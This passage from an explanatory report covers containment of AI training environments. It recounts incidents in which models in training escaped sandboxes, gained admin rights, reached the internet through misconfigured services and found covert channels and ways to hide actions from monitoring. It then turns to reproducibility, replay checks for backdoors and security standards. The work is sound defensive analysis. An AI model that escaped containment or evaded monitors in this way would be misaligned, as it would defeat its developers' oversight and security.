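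On 4 July agent activity overloaded the package service, which stopped working. The next day, after finding that agents had gained administrator rights over the service, staff took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July OpenAI blocked the vulnerable functions, restricted the kinds of request agents could make and removed a credential shared by many workloads. It reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's developer, and resumed the tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents reached the internet through a different flaw in the same service.

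The early July repair closed the known flaw, but the sandboxes still depended on a large program with a route to the internet, so the next unknown flaw had the same effect. If the packages had come from a curated copy on a server with no outgoing connection, the sandboxes could not have reached the internet through that server.

OpenAI also took 11 days to detect suspicious activity, from the first access on 8 July to 19 July. It began containment on 20 July and announced the incident on 21 July. Under a cap of 1 megabyte per second, stealing a terabyte would have taken 11.6 days, so a thief who began on 8 July would have been almost finished when the investigation started. A cap helps only if someone is watching for suspicious activity during the transfer.

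The May task also shows that isolation can make a task impossible. OpenAI did this unintentionally by blocking the internet, and the agent then looked for a way around the block. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to confirm that a challenge can in principle be solved, because agents facing an impossible one often look for other ways to complete it. For the laboratory, this means testing each reinforcement-learning task from inside the isolated sandbox before training starts, and removing any task whose files are missing from the offline copy.

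### Why two layers may protect no better than one

OpenAI concluded that its controls must be robust and independent of one another, across prevention, detection and mitigation. The laboratory's two promotion gates raised the same problem. A small calculation with hypothetical figures shows how much independence helps.

Suppose a sandbox fails to stop 2% of escape attempts and the firewall behind it fails to stop 5%. If the failures are independent, 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 of attempts, or 0.1%, get past both.

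Now suppose that both layers make an exception for the same package service, and that a fault there defeats both of them in 1% of attempts. In the other 99%, both layers still fail together 0.1% of the time. The total failure rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%, eleven times the earlier rate. Improving either layer would hardly change it. Reducing the firewall's failure rate from 5% to 1% would still leave a total of about 1.02%. Halving the rate of the shared fault would cut the total to about 0.6%.

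The security team in this example has an incentive to buy a better firewall because the firewall's failures are the ones the team can see. It would do better to look for anything that both layers trust, whether it is a service, an administrator's account, a settings file or a person.

Even the 0.1% is optimistic for a model in training. The calculation treats each failure as random, but a flaw in a program remains until someone fixes it. Amazon's training runs started about 26,000 sandboxes each, so a flaw that appears in one attempt in a thousand would appear about 26 times per run.

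### The name server and the offline world

After the July incident, OpenAI removed vulnerable shared services and tightened its network. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold, OpenAI reported in August. It then removed live internet access for all its frontier models during training and built what it calls an offline world, a stored copy of part of the web in which models can learn to search, browse and use applications.

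Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that models in training still have browsers, computer-use tools and places to run code, but these tools can reach only stored pages. Agents may communicate only with other agents that have permission. OpenAI says live internet access is unnecessary for training and for most evaluation.

On 20 September, a research model in training used a misconfigured name server to get limited internet access from this offline environment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model reached an outside chatbot. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

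A wrong setting is a more ordinary failure than an unknown flaw in somebody else's software, and it is easier to prevent because no supplier has to repair anything. A test that looks up an outside name through the name server after each settings change, and raises an alarm if it gets an answer, would catch this kind of mistake. Such a test can find only mistakes that someone anticipated, which is presumably why OpenAI spent the pause on a broader search.

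### What OpenAI's tests found

After July, OpenAI kept a few connections from its research environment to services for measurements, logs and sign-ins. During the pause, it had teams of agents, running its strongest cybersecurity models, look for weaknesses in the environment. Business Standard quotes the company as saying the agents found flaws in "almost every one of these services", which gave them limited forms of internet access. OpenAI says it has since installed fixes, tightened the network rules and informed the vendors.

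The agents also found ways out of their virtual machines and a way to pass messages between supposedly isolated tasks through hardware the tasks shared. One finding from this exercise, the Brotli flaw, has outside confirmation, since Brotli's developers have released corrected versions and published a record of the flaw.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI says the agents' search found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding their activity from the company's monitors. Routes may still exist that are difficult to use or that would set off an alarm, so the claim holds only while the monitoring works.

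On 22 October the outside evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities that they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the two groups that it had repaired every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the repairs.

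In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. Transluce and Goodfire will examine the models and OpenAI's own alignment tests. None of these assignments includes testing whether the cluster is cut off from the internet, so the evidence on that point still comes from OpenAI.

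OpenAI has a strong interest in getting this right, and agents that attack the boundary with full knowledge of the company's systems are a harder test than most organisations run. It intends to continue the attacks permanently. OpenAI says in its statement that they now form part of the safety cases, structured arguments based on evidence, that it uses to decide whether training can proceed. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, it admits that these safety cases are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. To check the result, an outsider would need permission to attack the cluster, and no published agreement mentions such permission.

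By November, OpenAI had described three layers of containment in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026): sandboxes, virtual machines, and network and cloud perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. It concluded from the July incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It therefore has a control that, according to IT之家, stops a research workload's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is built into the systems that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a way to stop the job.

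### Anthropic's single layer

In the three break-ins by Anthropic's models mentioned earlier, the models needed no flaw to reach the internet, because someone had mistakenly left access open in an outside partner's test environment. The models had been told that they had no access. Reviewing these cases, Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It said it should also have had explicit limits in the model's instructions, a procedure for checking that a sandbox is sealed, and monitoring that can step in during a test.

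OpenAI reported a similar case, in which a misconfiguration gave models access to the public internet during supposedly isolated exercises run by its testing partner Irregular. In both companies' cases, the people in charge believed the environment was isolated when it was not. Anthropic now asks partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. The sandbox's only outside connection should be to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service should stay outside the sandbox. Before the evaluation, partners should also let the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

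It also recommends that testers write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the second sentence turns out to be false, the model has been misinformed and hasn't been told to stay off the internet. Anthropic suspects that this contributed to its own incidents, because a model that believed it had no access could mistake real systems for part of the exercise.

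Anthropic says it set its own computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. It also made internal services verify one another's identity and retired some shared services. Most of this work began in April, before the July incidents, and about 150 product engineers temporarily moved to security, reliability and privacy. The block would not have prevented the incidents, which happened on a partner's machines, and Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to them.

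Anthropic also searched records of its recent internal evaluations. In tests run in its own sandbox software, it found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. These findings are Anthropic's own, and it said in August that it was planning an independent review with METR. It paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, and most had resumed by the end of August. In October, two weeks before OpenAI announced its offline training, Anthropic began restricting its newest models' access to the open internet, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

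### What it costs to go offline

An anonymous OpenAI security engineer complained on X in September that nearly every post he wrote drew five to ten comments asking why the companies didn't simply disconnect their models from the internet. He replied that training needs many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments in which models train. InfoCom also reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that separating data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety gain would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

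OpenAI has since answered part of this by resuming training without giving its models live internet access. But Adler's objection concerns a stricter separation that cuts off people as well as models. OpenAI's researchers presumably still sign in from elsewhere through some controlled route. That route is now part of the boundary, and anyone who takes over a researcher's laptop may be able to use it.

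The engineer's point about scale is stronger. A stored copy of the web has to meet the needs of thousands of people who keep inventing new tasks. Stored pages also don't change overnight or require a password, so a model that learned to browse on them may cope less well with live sites that do. OpenAI hasn't published how much the offline environment costs or whether models trained in it are worse at using the web. It plans to keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", as quoted by Engadget, but doesn't say what those safeguards would have to be.

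A laboratory of a dozen people has an easier task, because its coding assistant doesn't need the web and the packages for its tasks fit on a few disks. To find out what belongs in the copy, an engineer can run typical jobs for a week with default-deny egress and read the firewall's log of refused connections. Some entries will be requests for packages missing from the list. Others will come from programs trying to send usage statistics to their makers, and the jobs can run without that. The engineer should investigate any unfamiliar address before adding it to the list.

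## Do containers make training reproducible?

A container image holds the training framework and every package a job needs, so a laboratory can start the same software on any of its servers, today or next month. Containers are less reliable for two other kinds of reproducibility. Rebuilding an image from its recipe usually gives a different image, and whether training again gives the same weights depends mostly on things outside the container.

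Reproducibility matters for security because the obvious way to check whether an intruder altered a model is to repeat the training run and compare the results. This check works only if runs without tampering produce the same or nearly the same weights.

### Tags and digests

Researchers usually refer to an image by its tag, a readable label such as "trainer:stable". The publisher can move the tag to a different image at any time, which is how updates reach users. An image digest is a cryptographic hash of the whole image, so it refers only to that image.

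Suppose a job starts from a tag and one of its servers fails on the tenth day. If a colleague has since published a new version under that tag, the replacement server may fetch it, and the run continues on a mixture of two frameworks. A job that names a digest gets the same image or fails to start. Yan and colleagues used digests in all their training runs so that rollouts and grading would start from identical software. Amazon's cluster checks the registry whenever a job uses a tag, so that security fixes take effect. An image named by digest never changes, so someone has to move the laboratory to a newer digest to get those fixes, preferably between runs.

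A digest is also useless once nobody keeps the image. Some earlier Amazon benchmark runs stopped because the registry had deleted an expired base image (an image that others are built on). In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) tried to download 3,620 images that GitHub projects had published in 2023. They had the digest and address of each image, but less than two years after publication they could download only 1,541 (43%). The laboratory should copy every image it uses for a serious run to its own storage.

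Even the right container image includes only part of the software, because the kernel and the GPU driver belong to the server. Li and colleagues, who designed the campus system GPUnion, say that containers run on many machines regardless of driver or operating system. This means that a container will start on those machines, but it doesn't establish that the container will compute the same numbers on each.

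### Rebuilding an image from its recipe

A Docker image is built from a text file called a Dockerfile, which names a base image, lists the packages to install and copies in the laboratory's code. A colleague can review a thirty-line Dockerfile but not the several gigabytes of compiled programs in the image. If a second machine builds the same Dockerfile and gets the same digest, the laboratory knows that the first machine added nothing extra, such as code planted by an intruder.

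Two studies measured how often this check would work. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) built recipes from GitHub projects twice in a row on the same system. Malka and colleagues took builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023 and repeated them less than two years later.

| | Solarin | Malka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 2,000 projects | 5,298 builds |
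| Still built | 1,123 (56%) | 3,836 (72%) |
| Same digest | 30 (2.7%) | 0 |
| Same digest once Solarin fixed the timestamps | 209 more (18.6%) | not tested |
| Same version of every package | not measured | 70 of 1,096 pairs (6%) |

Solarin's result is the more surprising, since hardly any time passed between his two builds. Most recipes leave traces of when they ran, such as file creation times, installer logs and package manager caches. After he fixed the image's own timestamps, 43% of the comparison reports still showed different logs, 37% different caches or databases, and 20% different compiled files. Most of these differences are harmless, but an engineer who compares digests can't tell a harmless log entry from a malicious program.

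The contents also change over two years. A recipe that asks for a package without naming a version gets the newest one. In half of the pairs Malka and colleagues compared, at least 22.6% of packages had different versions. Missing base images explained only 43 of the failed builds.

The usual remedy is pinning, which the laboratory already uses for its packages. Solarin shows a recipe that gives identical digests after a few small changes, including naming the base image by digest, fixing the timestamp and specifying an exact version of Flask, a web framework. The recipe doesn't pin the packages Flask depends on, so builds a year apart might not match, though builds a minute apart do. Malka and colleagues found that recipes that follow such advice do somewhat better, but the advice explained only about 12% of the variation in exact package versions. Docker's official images, which specialists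 maintain, rebuilt in 88% of cases.

The laboratory needs to pin its packages so that every build starts from the same inputs, and make the build deterministic so that those inputs produce the same bytes. It has to record the hash of every package, including indirect dependencies, keep the old versions on its mirror, fix the timestamp, and delete logs and caches. Malka and colleagues point to package managers such as Nix and Guix, which are designed for repeatable builds and can produce images that Docker runs. Switching would take a small team some time, because everyone has to learn a new way of describing software. Neither study examined training images separately, but these are unlikely to be more reproducible, because they tend to be large and full of fast-changing packages.

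### Why identical software gives different weights

Job A can run twice from the same digest on the same data and still give different results. Training involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. A seed (the number that starts a random-number generator) is supposed to fix these choices, but Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* why it is not enough. With the same seed, an Nvidia GPU, an Apple GPU and an ordinary processor each draw different random numbers. Ordinary data-loading programs also deliver examples in a different order when the number of GPUs changes.

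Rounding causes a subtler problem. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right rounds 100.4 to 100 after each addition, so it ends with 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

Training consists largely of very long sums, and a GPU splits each one among thousands of threads. In the fastest method, each thread adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition can vary between runs, which changes the rounding. The software may also time several versions of an operation and choose one based on the results. If a job moves from four GPUs to eight, the sums split in different places. Chips also differ in their arithmetic. Some calculate a × b + c with one rounding and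 others with two, and some treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a difference in the last digit can grow.

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, where a computation gives the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, where it also gives that result on different hardware. The "deterministic mode" in most training frameworks offers only determinism. A container helps by fixing the versions of much of the software that affects the result, but it doesn't fix the GPU model, the number of GPUs, the driver or the timing of threads.

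### How far identical runs drift apart

In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on an AMD GPU and on an Nvidia GPU, with the same initial weights and the same data in the same order. With the vendors' own matrix software, the training losses on the two GPUs differed starting at the first step. The difference had a median of 0.75% and a maximum of 13% on web text, and a median of 1.19% and a maximum of 20% on computer code.

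They also changed how a run was divided among AMD GPUs every 40 steps, resuming from a checkpoint each time. The loss matched that of an uninterrupted run on one GPU until the first change, then drifted by up to 4.2%. A control run that stopped and resumed at the same points but stayed on one GPU matched exactly, so the drift came from the new division of work rather than from resuming. These figures come from a 4-bit number format that exaggerates the effect. When Rhyner and colleagues moved a model from two GPUs to four, 18 times as many predictions changed in the 4-bit format as in the more common 16-bit one.

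Whole training runs with the same recipe can vary enough to fail an automatic check. Fan and colleagues applied Nvidia's convergence check, which tests whether two loss curves agree, to pairs of runs with the same recipe. It rejected 151 of 702 pairs, or 22%, so they used its results only for information and never to block a recipe. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites earlier findings that two runs which differ only in such tiny effects can produce noticeably different models, and that a retrained model gets individual examples wrong that its predecessor got right.

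A trained model's output can vary too, which makes it harder to compare two models by their answers. The same paper reports that the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model moved by up to nine percentage points with batch size (how many requests the GPU handles together), number of GPUs and GPU generation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that answers can diverge even when the model always picks the most probable next token. Rhyner and colleagues asked a model 32 general-knowledge questions in deterministic 16-bit mode. Asking each question alone on one GPU gave identical answers when repeated. Compared with those answers, asking the questions in groups of four changed 3 of the 32, and spreading the groups over four GPUs changed 7.

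In reinforcement learning, this variation affects the model's weights. One program generates the rollouts, and another calculates each token's probability and uses it to update the model. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) shows a large gap between the two programs' probabilities, so the update treats the rollouts as if a slightly different model had written them.

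### What exact repetition costs

Engineers can remove this variation, with an overhead that depends on how much they want to hold fixed. The guarantee with the lowest overhead covers repeated runs on the same hardware, with the work divided in the same way. Rhyner and colleagues list a reported overhead of 2% for Nvidia's Megatron Core, a framework for training large models. *DASH* (2026) gives a higher figure, with throughput up to 37.9% lower in deterministic mode. Its own improvement speeds up the affected part of the calculation by up to 1.28 times. For finished models, *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) summarises work that made answers independent of batch size. This first reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and later engineering cut the loss to about 34%.

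| What stays identical | Reported by | Cost against ordinary execution |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated training on the same hardware and layout | Rhyner and colleagues, for Megatron Core | 2% |
| The same, with deterministic attention | *DASH* | Up to 37.9% lower throughput |
| A model's answers, whatever the batch size | *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* | About 34% after optimisation |
| 4-bit training across layouts and two GPU vendors | Rhyner and colleagues | 11.8 to 60.5% longer steps with large inputs |
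| Training that Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors can replay | Donaghy and colleagues | 5.2 to 6.8 times slower |

Each row has its own baseline, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Job A takes three weeks, so a 2% overhead would add about ten hours, and a run 5.2 times slower would take 109 days. CertiSum, Rhyner and colleagues' method, looks like a good compromise, and with large inputs it matched or beat their 16-bit training. But they tested it for 200 steps on at most four GPUs.

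Donaghy and colleagues have gone furthest in putting reproducible training into practice. At Gensyn, they trained a model of 1.6 billion parameters on 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs over 29.5 days. Because of the overhead and limited resources, they used about a tenth of the training text used for a comparable open model, and their model scores lower on benchmarks. Large companies appear to accept the overhead of narrower guarantees. *DASH* describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that DeepSeek-V4's training software is deterministic from end to end. The laboratory can probably accept the overhead of determinism on its own cluster, but not that of reproducibility on any hardware.

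### Isolation settings are part of the experiment

A sandbox's limits can change a result even when the software and the arithmetic stay the same. Yan and colleagues graded the known correct repair for each of 500 programming tasks from a standard test set. They graded every repair twice under each of 16 combinations of eight settings, including processor and memory limits, internet access, the user account and the time zone.

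The verdict on 481 tasks was the same under all settings. Fifteen correct repairs passed under some conditions and failed under others, 11 because outbound traffic was blocked and four because of a processor limit. Two more tasks failed because of their container images, and two gave inconsistent results. In a second set, the results of 115 of 2,401 tasks depended on the conditions, and 22 tasks ran out of memory with 8 gigabytes but passed with 16.

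Three per cent is a small share, and none of Amazon's main training runs used the 15 tasks. But the largest cause is blocked egress, which the previous section recommended as a security measure. If a laboratory trains on such a task with egress blocked, all eight attempts in a group will fail even if they are correct. The model then learns nothing from the group, and the GPU time is wasted. It is worse if one attempt passes by replacing the network call with a fake answer, because training will reinforce that trick.

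The laboratory can add the missing files to its offline copy or drop the 11 tasks, but it should not unblock the internet for them. It should also keep the limits fixed during a run, because rewards from before and after a change would measure different things. Declared settings can't be relied on to match the real ones. When Amazon's checking program compared sandboxes with their declared settings, 116 of 7,514 readings showed a mismatch between 8 and 16 gigabytes of memory.

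### When a rerun can expose tampering

A rerun exposes tampering only if the tampering changes the result by more than honest runs differ from each other. Crude faults are easy to detect this way. Fan and colleagues found that differences in rounding order changed the loss at the first training step by less than 2%, while loading the wrong weights or shifting the labels by one token changed it by more than 150%. Their check allows a 5% difference, well away from both.

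The changes a backdoor causes fall well within the normal variation between training runs. In experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, runs with almost the same training loss had backdoors of very different strength, so a laboratory comparing loss curves would have missed them. If its comparison also rejected 22% of pairs of untampered runs, as Nvidia's check did, engineers would soon start ignoring the warnings.

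If training repeats exactly, a single different bit shows that something changed. Donaghy and colleagues computed a hash of the whole training state at every step and published a checkpoint every 100 steps. An auditor can replay a step on one machine, which does the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn, and compare the hashes. Hashing took about 6 seconds a step and cut throughput by 22% on the full cluster, though the researchers expect to remove nearly all of that slowdown by moving hashing to the GPUs. Replaying all 80,957 steps on one machine is not feasible, so they want many volunteers to check a few steps each. The final hash proves little until volunteers have done this, and they have to trust Gensyn's library, which the company calls proprietary.

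Replay can detect weights that an intruder altered before job A saved them, which the laboratory's checkpoint log can't. An engineer loads checkpoint 80 on a separate set of identical servers, repeats the next four hours of training in deterministic mode and compares the result with checkpoint 81. This takes less than 1% of the run's compute, so it is practical if the laboratory already suspects a particular night. It works poorly as a routine check. If one of the 126 intervals is bad, replaying six at random finds it about 5% of the time, and replaying them all doubles the compute. A mismatch can also come from a faulty chip, so the engineer should repeat the replay before accusing anyone.

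Rerunning the training and comparing the weights doesn't detect poisoned data, because the same poisoned documents produce the same poisoned weights. Donaghy and colleagues accept that an audit only establishes which data and operations produced a model and doesn't remove its biases. A malicious package in the container image also goes undetected, because it has the same effect in both runs. Building the image again on another machine would reveal an intruder on the first build machine, but not a package that was already malicious when the laboratory pinned it.

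### A run record, and what a signature adds

Nobody can repeat a run without knowing what went into it. A run record for job A might contain the following.

| Item | Entry for job A | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Digest, plus the version of the recipe | Scheduler |
| Code and settings | Identifier of the reviewed code; hash of the settings file | Scheduler |
| Data | Dataset version 14 and its hash | Storage service |
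| Starting point and seeds | Random weights; one seed each for the weights and the data order | Scheduler |
| Hardware | GPU model and number, division of the work, driver and kernel versions | Server |
| Arithmetic | Number format; deterministic mode on | Scheduler |
| Limits | Processor, memory, user account, time zone | Scheduler, with a test from inside the container |
| Network policy | Default-deny egress; only the storage service, the scheduler and job A's other servers allowed | Scheduler, with a test connection |
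| Outputs | Hash and time of each of the 126 checkpoints | Storage service |

Most of these entries already exist in the laboratory's systems, so collecting them takes little work. Job A does not write any of them itself, because an intruder inside the job could then falsify them.

Someone who wants to hide a poisoned dataset could edit a plain text record, changing "version 14" to "version 13". Signed provenance makes such a change easy to detect, because the scheduler and the storage service each sign their entries, as the release gate signs models. Provenance also lets the gate check that this exact file came out of job A, and that job A used an approved image, reviewed code and an approved dataset. The gate's own signature doesn't show how the laboratory produced the weights. The gate can refuse a model that arrives without a record, such as one that somebody trained on a laptop and copied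 into the checkpoint store.

A signature shows who signed a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true. An intruder who takes over the scheduler can therefore sign false records. The attestation reports of encrypted GPU servers help because the hardware produces them, not the scheduler. Replay gives a second, independent check, since rerunning training from a false record is unlikely to reproduce the recorded hashes.

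Repeating a training run depends on keeping the image and data that its record refers to. If the registry deletes the image after six months, or somebody deletes version 14 of the data to save space, the signature remains valid but nobody can repeat the run. The laboratory should keep the image, the data and at least a few checkpoints for as long as the model, or any model built on it, stays in service.

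## What do standards and laws ask of training environments?

Most official documents on isolating training environments are advice that a laboratory is free to ignore. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 are binding, but their duties to protect model weights apply only to developers of the largest models and do not cover the hypothetical laboratory of a dozen people.

### Advice from security agencies

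The NCSC wrote its machine-learning principles for anyone who develops, deploys or runs a machine-learning system, and says they are neither a checklist nor a way to grade one. Principle 2.2, on development infrastructure, recommends least-privilege access to the training environment, logs of who reads and changes what, and approval by two people where necessary. Principle 2.3 adds version control that lets a team roll back to a known good dataset, and hashes or signatures for trained models. Neither principle calls for a separate training zone or limits on outbound traffic, so a laboratory could follow both with everything on one network.

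The principles also do not specifically cover reinforcement learning. The NCSC says that developers build reinforcement learning systems in a fundamentally different way and will probably need further security measures, which it leaves out of scope. This is a large omission, because it is during rollouts that a laboratory runs most of the code no one has read.

NCSC and CISA, the United States' cybersecurity agency, issued the non-binding *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023) jointly with other public bodies, a group of 23 from 18 countries. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI contributed. Under the heading "Secure your infrastructure", the agencies recommend access controls on models, data and training pipelines, including "appropriate segregation of environments holding sensitive code or data". This applies to research and development as well as deployment, but each developer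 decides what is appropriate. In the design section, the agencies advise developers to treat imported models and serialised weights as untrusted code, scan them and open them in a sandbox.

The agencies also recommend hashing or signing model files and datasets, including checkpoints, "as soon as the model is trained". Job A trains for three weeks, so hashing or signing its checkpoints only at the end would not reveal that an intruder had replaced one during the run.

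The guidelines cover every type of machine learning, so they apply to reinforcement learning, but they don't directly address model-written code. The closest recommendation is to restrict what AI components can do when they trigger actions such as editing files.

Later advice has extended these guidelines. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency and partners in five countries, expands the parts on deployment and operation for organisations that run models somebody else developed. The agencies recommend hardened containers or virtual machines, firewalls with lists of allowed connections, and a secure development zone where staff inspect an imported model before they tune it or train it further. The inspection suits a laboratory that starts from an openly available model. In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate added advice on hardware, including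 segmentation, signed drivers and firmware, and separate management networks with their own sign-in and audit records. A separate management network would make Eclypsium's attack on weights in memory harder.

### Standards from NIST and ETSI

NIST's SP 800-218A, from July 2024, is a voluntary guide that adapts the institute's general framework for secure software development to generative AI and other powerful general-purpose models. Task PO.5.1 of the framework is to separate and protect each development environment. For AI, NIST suggests using isolation, segmentation or containment to separate the environments in which code runs, as far as feasible. Task PO.5.3, which NIST added for AI, is to continuously monitor how software behaves in those environments. For model weights, NIST lists hashes, signatures, approval by several people and air-gapped environments (ones with no network connection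 to the outside) under PS.1.3, as options to choose according to the risk. Task PS.1.1 includes reward models among the things to store securely, which is the closest these documents come to protecting a grader. NIST published a draft revision of the general framework in December 2025.

NIST's 2017 container guide, SP 800-190, isn't specific to AI, but its advice fits a training cluster well. Section 4.3.4 recommends grouping containers on servers by purpose and sensitivity, so Jobs A and B could share a machine, but a rollout sandbox should not run beside a job that holds weights. Section 4.4.2 covers controlling outgoing container traffic, and section 4.4.5 recommends separate environments for development, testing and production. The guide predates the flaws in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, so an administrator has to add the GPU software to the guide's list of software to keep up to date.

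The European standards body ETSI sets firmer requirements in EN 304 223, its baseline standard for AI security. The standard grew out of a British government code of practice from January 2025 and an ETSI specification from the same year. Under principle 6, in clause 5.2.2, developers "shall" create dedicated environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls that enforce separation and least privilege. Principle 8 covers the release of hashes for model components that other organisations will use. The "shall" requirements bind only developers who claim to meet the standard, perhaps because a customer's contract requires it.

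### The European code of practice and California's SB 53

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers one way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta declined.

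Commitment 6 covers security. Under Measure 6.1, each company states which attackers its defences should stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. Under Measure 6.2, it adopts the protections in Appendix 4 or others that achieve the same objectives. Several of these apply to development systems. Appendix 4.3 restricts access to unreleased weights to authorised people and software, through interfaces that limit how much data can come out. Appendix 4.4, on insider threats, includes sandboxing models, for example in virtual machines, and checking training data for tampering. Listing sandboxes there means treating the model as a possible insider, much as OpenAI and Anthropic have had to do since their incidents.

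California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" (Business and Professions Code, section 22757.12(a)(7)). The law defines a large frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

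Because this clause covers modification, it is more useful against tampering than the European commitment, which mainly concerns theft and unauthorised access. But the company chooses its own practices, and the clause doesn't mention networks or sandboxes. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the published framework, so a company takes less legal risk if it describes its isolation vaguely. Unauthorised modification of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer that finds altered weights before release may not have to report them under that heading.

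### What RAND's higher levels demand of development systems

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with about 30 experts and defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professionals looking for easy targets, SL3 criminal groups and insiders, SL4 the ordinary operations of leading state hackers, and SL5 those states' top-priority operations. RAND calls the levels benchmarks for calibration, not a standard. The report covers only theft of weights, not integrity, although many of its measures protect integrity too.

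SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of good general practice. SL3 changes daily work in the development environment because even authorised researchers lose direct read access to the weights. They can instead use reviewed interfaces that return only what a task needs. They can also run any code they like, either in an environment whose total output stays below, for example, 1% of the weights' size per year, or in a room with no network connection. At most 100 people may use the output-limited environment, at most 50 may use the isolated room, and at most 20 may copy the weights. The segmented laboratory falls short of SL3 because its notebooks can read both sets of checkpoints.

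At SL4, weights stay in physically isolated setups, and hardware limits the data that leaves them. RAND suggests an annual limit of perhaps 5% of the weights' size. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. At that rate, a thief would need 20 years to copy the model, compared with 11.6 days under the cap discussed earlier.

Reinforcement learning is hard to do within such a limit. If each rollout sends 80 kilobytes of commands and other text from the model to a sandbox outside the protected setup, the yearly allowance would cover 625,000 rollouts. Reflection's Beam model used more than 100 million in about four weeks. A developer would have to put the sandboxes inside the protected setup, which RAND allows to be as large as a data centre. Code that nobody has read would then run on the same side of the boundary as the weights, and the developer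 would need another strong boundary between them.

The experts disagreed most about measures like this. Some told RAND that output limits are extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and harmful to research. RAND concludes that no organisation can currently meet SL5, which adds a completely isolated network.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun turning that level into detailed requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They lead a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from the large AI companies, and they want those companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, a draft, builds on NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. It is not binding, and it covers protecting integrity as well as preventing theft.

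In the draft, development and training take place on an air-gapped network. The network contains weight enclaves, isolated areas that each occupy a single building and run only code that staff have tested and signed. AI models carry out experiments in confined environments on the wider network, outside the enclaves. This keeps code that no one has read away from the weights, but rollouts would still have to cross an enclave boundary with limited bandwidth. Thiergart and colleagues say that training spread over several sites may be infeasible under their rules. New data waits in a staging area for automated checks and human review, although they say that no current method reliably detects poisoned data from a capable attacker. They also name misaligned models as a threat, but leave measures specific to them for later versions.

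*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends RAND's earlier framework by proposing five similar levels for protecting the techniques and know-how behind a model. Isolation does less to protect this knowledge, because an employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation.

### The documents side by side

In the table, "none specified" means that the provisions on training environments leave the matter to the developer.

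| Document | Separate environments | Egress limits | Sandboxing of untrusted code | Integrity checks | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC principles | None specified; least privilege | None specified | None specified | Hashes or signatures; rollback | Access logs |
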